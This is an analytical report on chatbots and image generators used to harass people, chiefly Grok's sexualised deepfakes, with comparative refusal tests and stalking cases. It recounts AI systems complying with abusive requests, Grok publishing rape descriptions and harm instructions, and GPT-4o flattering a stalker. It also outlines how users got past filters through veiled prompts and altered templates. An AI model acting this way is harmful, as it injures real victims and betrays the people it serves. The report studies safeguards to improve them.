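None of these January restrictions covered Grok's own app or website. X had also promised to block revealing images wherever local law prohibited them, but PBS reported that week that the standalone app still generated explicit material.

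The app and website had always been more permissive. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that allowed adult content, including full nudity. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. It also found deepfakes of politicians and images of people who appeared to be minors, and it was still finding apparent minors in Grok's output on 19 January. The analysis shows that the service would make images far more explicit than those in the public replies, but not what share of Grok's private use was sexual, because the conversations that outsiders can see are presumably not typical.

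The app's pictures reached fewer people because users had to choose to share them. Outsiders couldn't count the images that stayed private, so the smaller outcry doesn't show that the app did less harm. Some users probably moved to the app in January to get more explicit pictures, but no published figure shows how many did.

### Tests after the restrictions

The nine Reuters reporters tested Grok's private chatbot from 14 to 16 January, just as X announced its ban, and again on 27 and 28 January. Grok complied with 82% of requests in the first round and 67% in the second. The Independent reports that Reuters couldn't determine whether the model, the company's policy or chance was responsible for the change. With so few requests, a difference this large would arise by chance at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The retest is therefore only weak evidence of any improvement,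 though it strongly suggests that the chatbot still complied most of the time.

In 31 of the 45 first-round cases in which Grok complied, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. One reporter asked for a bikini picture of a shy male colleague to share around the office as a joke. He then told Grok that the man had been abused as a child, asked for a more outrageous pose and later said that the man was crying, and Grok kept producing images. Rules about the public feed would not have helped here, just as they would not have helped with Joshua Stilman's private threats.

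The protections in place seem to have covered women better than men. A male reporter for The Verge uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so for free in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

One explanation is that xAI wrote its filter in response to the complaints, most of which concerned women. If so, it repeated its approach of May 2025, when it fixed how Grok handled the kind of request that had appeared in the news. The Center's figures suggest that men were a minority of the people affected but not a negligible one, since about a third of the sexualised images in its estimate did not show women.

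The later evidence consists of examples that journalists found, which show what Grok could still do but not how often it did it. In April, NBC reported that people were still creating sexual deepfakes with Grok. X's safety account replied that X strictly prohibited non-consensual explicit deepfakes and the use of its tools to undress real people.

In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) described a review of hundreds of public links to images and videos on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised material, including photorealistic videos of celebrities and of the American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Several showed a scantily dressed woman gripped in a giant man's hand, and one prompt described her pleading with him to stop. After WIRED contacted the companies, the material it had found became unavailable.

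The pages had no time stamps, so some of the images may have dated from before the restrictions. They also weren't a random sample, because Grok doesn't appear to make such images public by default and somebody had to share each link. But some of the links had appeared on X within days of the review. This is evidence against the idea that private defaults contain the harm, because users made the images in private and then shared them on X, which has hundreds of millions of users. The extra step presumably deterred some people, but X's restrictions on Grok's public account couldn't stop the rest.

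The giant-hand videos also show how users adapt. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the findings, adds that people had learned to replace direct requests with veiled descriptions. A filter for requests to remove clothes would probably miss a scene about a giant. The article also reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

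On Grok's public X account, the minimal-attire share fell sharply and Grok ignored requests for bikinis. On the app and website, the clearest change was a subscription requirement, in place by 19 March, and paying users could apparently still make explicit images of real people. Social Media Today took WIRED's findings as a sign that xAI had restricted access to image generation rather than improving its safeguards. That reading fits the app and website better than the public account, for which it is too simple.

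WIRED's review appears to be the most recent outside check with published results. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over the images, X said it had acted promptly to tighten Grok's protections and that offenders had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The statement concerned explicit material, especially of minors, and some of those users may well have had to get around the safeguards. But it poorly describes the flood of images on X, where simple requests were enough. X gave no refusal rate that would let anyone check whether the protections now work.

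### What the episode supports

The episode strongly supports the view that product design affects the volume of abuse. About the same proportion of Grok's images sexualised women in Bouchaud's sample, which ended on 1 January, as in the counts for the following week. The number of sexualised images therefore seems to have grown because people made many more images of every kind. Making edits easier and advertising them can multiply abuse even if users' intentions stay the same. The paywall then cut the number of images by perhaps four fifths, although Grok would still undress people for anyone who paid.

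This evidence is weaker for the design choices that critics of Grok emphasise most. X let users tag Grok under a stranger's post and made its replies publicly visible both before and after the flood, so the before-and-after figures can't show how much harm those features caused. Publicity, which is hardly a design feature, and payment account for more of the measured changes.

Refusals have the better record of stopping a specific kind of request. In May 2025 and again in January 2026, Grok largely stopped granting the requests that had caused the scandal, while its replies remained public. If Grok had refused such requests in December as it did in May, the editing feature and Musk's posts would probably have led to many silly pictures but far fewer abusive ones. But a company can easily let refusals lapse or apply them in only some parts of its product. Outsiders had to test the filter repeatedly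 to learn that it didn't cover men, leotards or the app.

Oh calculated that even at the lower rate of 1,500 images an hour, X was generating 20 times as much sexualised deepfake material as the five largest dedicated websites combined. That gives little support to the view that specialised tools matter more. Those sites offer more explicit material, so a count of images understates their share of the harm, but the mainstream product was clearly a major source during those weeks. It is less clear where determined users went afterwards, because no public count covered Grok's own app.

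Stopping strangers from tagging Grok under other people's photos, without changing the model, would have been a cleaner test of the design argument, but none of the January restrictions did this.

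## Image generators that do not publish what they make

Most image generators show an edited photo only to the person who asked for it. A man who wants to use one to humiliate a colleague has to save her photo, upload it, write the request, download the result and then send or post it. In early January 2026, he could have tagged Grok under her post on X and typed one line. A private tool adds several small steps, but it still leaves him with a file he can use however he likes.

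OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft Designer all return their images privately, so comparing them with Grok helps separate the effect of distribution from the effect of refusals. If they made images like Grok's about as readily but large numbers didn't appear in public, Grok's distribution probably mattered more. If they refused more requests, their filters explain more of the difference.

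### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on 4chan and X. Journalists linked them to Microsoft Designer, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions.

The first safeguards to fail were Microsoft's filters. Its Designer tool was meant to block objectionable images, but members of a Telegram group discussed ways to get around the filters, and Graphika traced the pictures of Taylor Swift to a 4chan community that had a daily challenge to produce them. A stricter rule about uploads would have made no difference, because the model could already produce Swift's likeness without a photo. This method doesn't work on most people, because the model must have learned a person's face from its training data.

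Designer's private default didn't help either, because these users wanted an audience. X then failed to stop the images from spreading or to remove them quickly, and one post had more than 47 million views before it came down. X said it would suspend accounts that helped spread the images, but people kept resharing them and they reached other platforms. On 27 January, X blocked searches for Swift's name, then restored them two days later. Swift's fans also buried the images by flooding the relevant hashtags with pictures of her concerts, a defence most victims don't have.

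Microsoft then changed the model behind Designer to prevent a repeat, but the change covered only Microsoft's tool. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, had produced explicit images and videos of Swift from a prompt that didn't ask for nudity.

X could probably have prevented more of the harm than Microsoft. People who treat a filter as a challenge would have tried other generators if Microsoft's Designer had refused their requests. Removing the images quickly from X would have prevented most of the views, whichever generator people used.

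The case also shows that a private default can protect the typical victim very well and still do little to reduce total views, because a few pictures of celebrities can account for most of those views. If one privately made image in a million spread as widely as that post did, those rare images alone would raise the average by 47 views per image, almost as many as the 50 viewers per public reply in the earlier examples.

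### Rules and defaults

The table compares the four products. The Microsoft entry describes Designer as of January 2024 because none of the later tests included it.

| Product | Photos of real people | Written rule | Refusals in outside tests | Who sees the result at first | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Users can upload them | No edits of real people without explicit consent | Mixed | The user | Bikini edits of clothed women |
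| Gemini | Users can upload them | No sexually explicit content | Mixed, and the weakest of the three tested | The user | Bikini edits, which users traded on Reddit |
| Meta AI | Users can upload them | No non-consensual intimate images | Refused in both image tests | The user | One 4chan user's claim that it still made celebrity deepfakes |
| Microsoft Designer | Not needed for celebrities | No objectionable images | Users got around them | The user | The Swift images |

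OpenAI has the broadest rule. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to create images to harass someone, or to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. ChatGPT can't enforce the consent requirement alone because it can't verify consent. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, requires users who upload pictures of people to attest that they have consent, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

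When WIRED asked about bikini edits in December 2025, a Google spokesperson cited a narrower rule, the company's ban on sexually explicit content, which a bikini picture may not violate. Google also has a broader rule. Yang and colleagues compared the companies' policies and found that both Google and OpenAI explicitly prohibit harassment as well as sexual content. An image made to humiliate a colleague would therefore probably violate either company's policy.

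Meta told Reuters that it firmly opposes creating or sharing non-consensual intimate images and that its AI tools would not comply with requests for them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In the tests that followed, Meta's tools mostly did not comply with such requests.

### What the tools agreed to make

In May 2025, Google released Try It On, which lets shoppers upload a photo of themselves and see how they would look in a garment. Journalists uploaded pictures of famous men and chose women's clothes. *Google's New AI Puts Breasts on Minors* reports that the tool added breasts to photos of J. D. Vance, Sam Altman and Pope Leo XIV, and that it did the same to photos of children.

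The test is a useful exception to the usual pattern because the tool's user picks a photo and a shirt instead of writing a request. Yang and colleagues found that refusals depend mostly on the wording of the instruction, and here the user wrote no instruction for the model to refuse. Google would have had to check the person in the photo or the finished picture, or train the model not to alter bodies. It could also have limited whose photos people could upload, but that would have required a way to recognise the shopper.

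The WIRED report of December 2025 is the best evidence that private chatbots could make the same kind of picture as Grok. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises its findings. In a Reddit thread called "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy", users exchanged prompts for changing women's clothes in photos. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and another supplied the deepfake. WIRED found in its own limited tests that basic prompts in plain English could turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures.

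OpenAI told WIRED that it had loosened some of its guardrails earlier that year for adult bodies in nonsexual situations. It also said that its policy prohibits altering another person's likeness without consent and that it bans accounts that generate explicit deepfakes. The looser guardrails undermine the policy, because a filter that treats swimwear as nonsexual will allow an altered picture of a woman in a swimsuit whether or not she consented.

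About three weeks later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every request in the Reuters test, perhaps because the reporters said that the person hadn't agreed. One reporter asked Grok for an image of a friend's sister in a purple bikini and added, "I didn't ask her permission to do this". Without that sentence, the request is much like the one on Reddit. Google and OpenAI may also have tightened their filters because of WIRED's questions or the scandal over Grok. Sending the same photos with and without the sentence about permission would help show which explanation is right.

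In June 2026, WIRED tested other chatbots with the kind of prompt that had produced Grok's videos of famous women in a giant's grip. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude all blocked it as inappropriate, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Gemini rejected one request but eventually made an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. The scene was degrading but didn't involve a request to undress anyone, so the three refusals suggest that those chatbots' safeguards covered more than a list of garments.

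ChatGPT did less well in the newest test. On 1 October 2026, the Guardian published an experiment in which a reporter asked four chatbots to remove a woman's hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did it, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). Gemini at first refused to remove clothing or head coverings without consent, but showed the woman's hair when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. Claude, which doesn't make images, said it wouldn't make the edit even if it could. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress, and ChatGPT explained that this would expose her body. Grok then offered a "less explicit version", in which underwear might replace the dress.

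Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) notes that the portraits were simulated. ChatGPT therefore didn't break OpenAI's rule about real people, although it's unclear whether it could detect that the woman didn't exist. In one of its refusals to Reuters in January, ChatGPT had objected to altering people's clothing without their consent. By October, it was removing religious clothing without asking about consent. The model had presumably changed in between, but the more likely reason is that bare skin triggers the safeguard and consent matters only when the user mentions it. Gemini did mention consent unprompted when it refused, but a small change in wording got past the refusal.

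These tests all used ordinary requests, and people who try harder get further. In June 2026, the BBC reported that the British security company Mindgard had made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent images by slightly altering a well-known prompt template. The weakness affected GPT-5.4, by then no longer OpenAI's newest model, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) adds that OpenAI introduced new safeguards and that the researchers then found other ways around them. The prompt didn't ask for violence or sex, and the reports don't describe edits of real people's photos, so this is stronger evidence about the reliability of the filters than about harassment. *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern,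 2026) reports that in October researchers also defeated both companies' filters against nude images and found newer models more vulnerable.

Meta AI has the best record in these tests, and it also did well in a separate audit of text conversations. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) had an AI model try to talk chatbots into producing harmful content over many turns, with 60 attempts on each app or developer interface. The attempts succeeded 5% of the time on Meta AI, 38% on ChatGPT's app and 67% on Gemini's app. Meta's protection came from a classifier that blocked the conversation before the model could answer, which Steel and colleagues call blunt but effective. They didn't measure how often any of the products refused harmless requests, so Meta AI may also block many of those.

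Any such ranking may be outdated within months. In a memo on the same audit, Steel and colleagues report that one Gemini update left the overall failure rate about the same but made some harms easier to elicit and others harder.

### Fewer images or fewer viewers

The closest comparison between a public and a private product comes from late December 2025. WIRED's findings came out about a week before Musk's posts, so ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all turning photos of clothed women into bikini pictures at roughly the same time. The two private chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini, also had very large numbers of users. Steel and colleagues put the combined reach of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI at well over a billion people. Yet there was no wave of complaints from women finding thousands of ChatGPT or Gemini edits under their own posts.

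If abusers had been posting those edits on that scale, the women would have noticed, even if they couldn't tell which tool had made them. The absence of posts on that scale is therefore fairly good evidence that private output and the extra steps prevent a lot of public harassment. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* drew the same contrast at the time, noting that Grok published its images instantly, while ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana did not.

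Refusals could also explain part of the difference. WIRED showed that the private chatbots sometimes complied, but not how often, and a chatbot that complies once in twenty tries hinders an abuser more than one that complies every time. The Reuters test gives a rough figure for requests that mention the lack of consent. If the reporters put all 55 of their first-round requests to each competitor, 55 refusals out of 55 means the true success rate was probably below about 5%, compared with 82% for Grok.

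The next table applies those two rates to 1,000 abusive attempts, assuming that 50 people see each public image and one person sees each private image.

| Type of tool | Abusive images | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive and public | 820 | 41,000 |
| Permissive and private | 820 | 820 |
| Strict and public | 50 | 2,500 |
| Strict and private | 50 | 50 |

Making the permissive tool private reduces views by 98%, and making it strict reduces them by 94%. A different guess about the audience could easily reverse the order. But only making it strict reduces the number of images. Grok's own app is an example of the second row.

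The calculation probably overstates how well the private chatbots' refusals work, since most abusers wouldn't mention consent. It also understates the benefit of private distribution, because it assumes the same number of attempts in every row. On X, each successful edit showed other users what Grok would do, whereas users of a private tool don't see anyone else succeed unless they look for a place to share results. The Reddit thread was such a place, where strangers could see requests, prompts and finished pictures. Reddit, not the company whose model had made the picture, eventually restricted the audience. It removed the sari photo and the deepfake after WIRED alerted it, and it banned the community.

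People who wanted to undress someone in a photo also had good reason to choose Grok over ChatGPT, because Musk had joked about bikini pictures and Grok had a reputation for permissiveness. This would widen the gap between Grok and its competitors even if they all had the same filters and visibility settings.

The private chatbots were making some of the same pictures, so the comparison suggests that they caused no public flood because they didn't publish them. It favours refusals for stopping people from obtaining images that they mean to keep, send privately or use as a threat. The comparison can't measure how much distribution and refusals each contribute.

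Privacy also depends on the app rather than the model. Google and OpenAI sell access to their image models through developer interfaces, and Yang and colleagues paid about four cents per image for Gemini and one cent for GPT. A developer could connect such a model to a bot that replies in public, recreating Grok's design. The supplier's private default would then no longer apply, leaving only its filters and its rules for developers as safeguards. Those filters may be weaker than the ones in the app. In the audit of text conversations, attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 62% of the time through the developer interface and 38% in the app, but the two mostly ran different models, so the app's extra safeguards may not explain the difference.

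### Abuse that nobody else sees

The tests by journalists and researchers measure only one factor in the formula, the share of attempts that succeed. Outsiders don't know how many people try to make abusive images with private image generators, or how often. ChatGPT could refuse 99% of such requests and still produce many abusive images if enough people asked.

Grok's public replies made non-consensual sexualised images much easier to study, though not simple. In early January, Copyleaks, a company that detects manipulated media, saw roughly one such image a minute in Grok's public photo tab. Within days, others counted thousands an hour. Some of that gap reflects rapid growth, and Copyleaks probably saw only a portion of the output. Nobody can do even a rough check like this on images that people make in private chats.

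A private image usually comes to light only if the user shares it, threatens someone with it or leaves it where another person finds it. Even then, the victim may be unable to tell which tool made it. If one abusive image in 10,000 led to a public report naming the tool, there would be a 90% chance of no report after users had made 1,000 such images. The chance would still be 37% after 10,000 images, and would be close to zero after 100,000. If the true reporting rate were one in a million, even 100,000 images would probably produce no report. Since no outsider knows the rate, they can't tell from a lack of reports whether people abuse a tool every day or hardly ever.

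The absence of a flood of harassing images from these generators is much better evidence about how many are published than about how many are made. A woman sees what strangers post under her photo, but not what a colleague makes on his phone and keeps.

Forum data don't fill the gap. The study of 4chan's request board couldn't trace clothing edits, the kind people were making with Gemini and ChatGPT, to a model. People who can get a picture from a chatbot also don't need to request it on 4chan, so the board would mostly attract those whom the chatbots had refused or who wanted something more explicit.

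Audits have mostly avoided the subject. Steel and colleagues included non-consensual intimate images among their six categories of harm, but they only asked chatbots for help finding tools that make them, and they recommend that future audits test image generation itself. Those requests still matter, because a chatbot that refuses to undress a woman but recommends a site that will do it has not prevented the abuse. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues did test image editing, but its three harmful instructions were generic requests to add unsafe content, make it more prominent or make it more persuasive. None of its standard instructions asked the system to change what someone was wearing, so Gemini's 87% block rate in that test doesn't rule out a high success rate for bikini edits.

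Reuters and the Guardian avoided harming anyone by testing with their reporters' own photos and simulated portraits. More tests like these would be inexpensive, and repeating them after each new release would show whether the safeguards were improving, but not how much abuse takes place.

The companies know more, since they process every request. OpenAI could publish how many accounts it has banned for making sexual images of real people, and all the companies could report how many edits of real people's photos their filters block. These figures would be incomplete, because a company can count only what it detects. A rising number of bans could also mean more abuse or better detection. It would be better for independent reviewers to examine a random sample of edits, including those the filters allowed. But this would show strangers the private photos of people who have done nothing wrong,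 and many users would reasonably object.

The companies also have little commercial reason to look for abuse. Steel and colleagues argue that a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to competitors, while one that refuses too little faces no comparable penalty, since often nobody besides the user learns of the harm. Their argument concerns harm to the chatbot's own users. The incentive is weaker still for image abuse, because the woman in the picture may never have been a customer.

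Police searches are one of the few ways outsiders learn what someone made in private. Investigators could list the AI platforms on James Strahler's phone because they already had a reason to examine it. Cases like his show which tools a determined abuser had, but they provide almost no evidence about the much larger number of people who might make one picture, show it to nobody and never come to police attention.

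## Chatbots: abusive text, impersonation and conversations made public

A man who wants to insult or threaten an ex-girlfriend can write the messages himself, so refusing to write a short abusive message prevents less abuse than refusing to make a fake nude. Chatbots matter more when they give an abuser something he couldn't easily produce alone. They can post the abuse from a famous account, keep up conversations in another person's name, turn a grievance into a long, professional-looking report, or keep telling him that he is right.

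### Grok's public text replies

In July 2025, several X users got Grok to write graphic descriptions of raping Will Stancil, a civil rights researcher. CNN reported that Stancil documented the posts in screenshots and wrote that he was "more than game" if any lawyers wanted to sue X. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that Grok also published instructions for harming him. Around the same time, Grok praised Hitler, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

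xAI had changed Grok's instructions shortly before. On 6 July it uploaded new system prompts to GitHub, a site for sharing code. One of them told Grok that its answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them well. xAI later blamed a different change. In its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

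The timing fits xAI's account slightly better, because the posts about Stancil began on 8 July, within hours of the update and two days after xAI published the new line. But xAI may not have started using the line on the day it published it. The company removed the line on the night of 8 July, after shutting down Grok's replies, so the removal doesn't show which change was responsible. Neither explanation involves retraining the model. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence of instructions can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

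The public account made the consequences of the abuse much worse, although it didn't cause the abuse by itself. X users had been able to question Grok in comment threads since March, and this wave began only after the instructions changed. If Grok had used the same instructions only in a private app, each description would have gone to the person who asked for it. He could still have posted it, but under his own name and to his own followers. On X, Grok published the descriptions from an account that many people consulted for facts, and anyone reading could ask for another.

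Privacy would have done less to prevent harm from the instructions for harming Stancil, because one dangerous reader is enough and a private chatbot would still have given them to the person who asked. Refusal was the better safeguard here. It should also have been easy, because a request to describe the rape of a named member of the public is recognizable from its words alone, whereas a photo doesn't show whether a woman agreed to a bikini edit. Refusing would have hardly affected ordinary users.

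xAI's fastest remedy was nevertheless a change to the product. By the afternoon of 8 July, Grok had apparently stopped giving text answers in public and was posting only images, and later it stopped posting those too. A company can switch off a public account before it knows which instruction caused the problem. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

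Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check one of the model's safeguards, though people who put product design first tend to describe such safeguards as uncheckable. The Wall Street Journal could see from GitHub's logs when xAI added and removed the line about political incorrectness. But if xAI's explanation is correct, the harmful instructions came from elsewhere in the code, and someone who read only the published prompt would have wrongly blamed that line.

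The repair also left the public account in place. Less than six months later, the same account was posting sexualised edits of women's photos.

### Chatbots in someone else's name

Meta's AI Studio lets users create chatbot characters with their own names, personalities, tones and pictures, and share them on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to HotHardware's *Meta Allegedly Made Flirty AI Chatbots Of Taylor Swift & Other Celebs*. In August 2025, Reuters found dozens of flirtatious bots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and other celebrities without permission. Users had made many of the bots, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" bots of Swift, according to Horwitz's *Taken*. The bots presented themselves as the actual celebrities, according to HotHardware.

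The most serious example was a public chatbot of Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor. When asked for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image and added, "Pretty cute, huh?" Bots of adult celebrities responded to requests for intimate content.

Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots before the story appeared. It acknowledged that the bots broke its rules and blamed enforcement failures, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Meta was also introducing safeguards to protect teenagers from inappropriate conversations with AI. Because those safeguards concern the people who talk to the bots, they would do little for an adult whose name and face a bot uses.

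Meta already had a suitable rule but failed to apply it. The company could have checked a bot's name and picture before letting its creator share it. Famous names are easy to recognise, although users would misspell them and a strict check would also block some satire. Alternatively, staff could have reviewed bots once they became popular. Three bots, including two of Swift, had more than 10 million interactions in total, so reviewing a few bots by hand would have covered a large share of the use.

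The model could have provided a second safeguard. A request for a picture at the beach is harmless when the character is fictional, but the system had the bot's name. It should have refused to make a shirtless picture of a real 16-year-old even if nobody had checked the bot beforehand.

These measures work best for celebrities and worst for people like the woman whom James Florence impersonated. A list of famous names wouldn't include her. Bots that tell strangers how to find someone can also do great harm with far too few users to trigger a review. A filter that checked characters' descriptions for home addresses, telephone numbers and workplaces would be more likely to catch these bots. It would sometimes block a restaurant's booking assistant, but the restaurant could ask for an exception.

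Refusing sexual conversations in a real person's name would also have made Florence's bots less useful, if the system could detect that the person was real. It usually can't when the woman isn't well known, because her name looks like any invented character's. The company could ask the creator whether a character is a real person, but Florence would have lied. Character.AI, another service for building and sharing chatbot characters, has the same problem, since its users have also made bots of real people.

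An impersonation bot also differs from a fake image in that it keeps producing new material. Removal is a stronger remedy for bots than for images, because deleting a bot stops its conversations at once, while deleting one copy of a picture leaves the others in circulation. But the victim has to learn that the bot exists. Florence's victim could hardly have searched every chatbot site for bots impersonating her, and a victim may not learn of a bot until a stranger comes to their door.

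### Help that only the abuser sees

Limits on public replies and shared bots do not affect a stalker who uses a chatbot in private. The company can have the model refuse or disagree with him, and it can watch for signs of danger, suspend his account or warn the police.

Brett Dadig, who stalked and threatened 11 women, was sentenced to nearly four years in prison in October 2026, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). 404 Media reported that he described ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend". The evidence that ChatGPT encouraged him is weaker than the headlines suggested. According to Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, the indictment was relaying Dadig's own claim, and a man facing prison has reason to share the blame. FindLaw notes that OpenAI was not a defendant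 and that prosecutors did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

A chatbot's refusal probably wouldn't have stopped Dadig, since he ignored judges and police. Two of his victims obtained protection orders, and he violated both. When gyms and businesses in one city banned him, he moved on to another, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. If ChatGPT did encourage him, its agreement did more harm than any information it gave him.

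#### The reports about Jane Doe

*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026) gives a much more detailed account of a chatbot's alleged role in harassment. Edelson PC filed the complaint in April 2026 for a San Francisco woman who is suing OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Doe has not seen his chat logs, so her allegations draw on the documents he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails to OpenAI on which he copied her.

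Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur in a severe mental health crisis, came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, told him that he was a "level 10 in sanity". After the breakup, he used it to write dozens of psychological reports about her. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another gave her a D-minus for her behaviour, supposedly measured across twelve dimensions. Some cited a clinical reference style that doesn't exist. He sent material like this to her family, friends, managers and business associates.

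In her complaint to OpenAI, Doe wrote that this humiliation "would have been impossible otherwise". That is probably too strong, since he could have sent the same people an angry letter. But writing dozens of structured reports by hand would have taken him far longer. Relatives and colleagues who would have ignored a rant might also have read a document with scores and technical terms, and some might have wondered whether a professional had assessed her.

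OpenAI's usage policies already prohibited harassment and the scoring of people by their social behaviour or personal traits. Doe argues that the model could have declined to characterise real, named people. That rule would be far too broad, because it would block questions about a politician's record or a difficult boss. The user could also have evaded it by writing "my ex" and adding her name afterwards.

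A narrower refusal would be more useful. The model could decline to write official-looking reports that diagnose or grade a private person, whether or not the user gave a name. People could still ask for advice about a breakup. Few would lose anything they needed, and abusers would have to write the most persuasive part themselves.

Model behaviour other than refusals also matters here. Even without the reports, an agreeable chatbot could have strengthened his belief that Doe was the abuser and he was the victim. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it considered "overly flattering or agreeable". In August it acknowledged that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions". A model that kept pointing out that it had heard only one side would have given him less to forward and less reason to feel vindicated. That is a change in how a model answers, which counting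 refusals or testing single prompts would not measure.

OpenAI also had several chances to act on the account. On 28 August 2025, its systems flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company deactivated his account and rejected his appeal. The next day it restored the account, apologised and told him the deactivation had been a mistake. Within days he sent OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that gave Doe's full name, and the team replied about his login problem.

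About eleven weeks after OpenAI restored the account, Doe reported him herself. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She alleges she never heard from the company again. In late December, he left her a voicemail suggesting that she might not walk away "with your legs intact". Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and with assault with a deadly weapon.

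An incident on 31 December shows why account history matters. The man had ChatGPT convert a sentence into Base64, a code that makes text unreadable until someone decodes it, and sent the result to Doe and her family with instructions to have any AI decode it. The sentence stated that Doe had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. A filter checking only those words couldn't distinguish a stalker from a worried relative, but someone who had also read Doe's November report would have recognised a threat.

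OpenAI told reporters that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses "in sensitive moments" and was working closely with mental health clinicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Better responses might help a user in crisis, but they don't address Doe's complaint that nobody acted when she wrote to the company. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May.

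A suspension would have been a limited remedy, since he could have opened another account or used a competitor's chatbot. It would still have interrupted him, and he would have lost access to a service he trusted more than any person he knew. Doe could report him only because he had told her what he was doing and copied her on his emails. Most victims of private AI use have no such evidence. A company that wants to hear from them needs a reporting channel for people who aren't its customers, with staff who can look at the reported account.

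#### A report to the FBI

OpenAI handled another case very differently, reporting the user to the FBI. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, began telling ChatGPT about his breakup in March 2026, and his messages soon turned to raping and killing his ex-girlfriend. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, explains that OpenAI has a team that can review users' conversations when its systems detect a possible plan to hurt someone. In serious cases the company may alert the police, though it rarely does.

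In May, federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of Zhou's messages. A deputy read them as rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Police checked on the woman, who had saved screenshots of threats and insults Zhou had sent from numbers generated by several apps. Police arrested Zhou that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, under a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction on his record. The court gave him eight years' probation, and Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that two of those years include electronic monitoring.

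The file the deputy read contained only Zhou's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, so the case provides no evidence about whether the model refused, helped or tried to calm him down. Detection was the useful safeguard, because even a perfect refusal would have left the woman in the same danger. If a refusal had led Zhou to stop confiding in ChatGPT, the police might have learned of his plans later or not at all.

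The process may have been slow. According to Asia Business Daily, Zhou wrote in March that he would kill her "by the end of this month". If that is right, his deadline had passed before the sheriff's office received the messages in May. It isn't clear how much of the delay was due to OpenAI and how much to the FBI.

False alarms are also a serious problem for detection when dangerous users are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 10,000 is planning to harm someone. A system that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,000 dangerous users and almost 100,000 harmless ones, so about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. Harmless users may be flagged because many people say violent things about an ex-partner without meaning them, and some are writing fiction.

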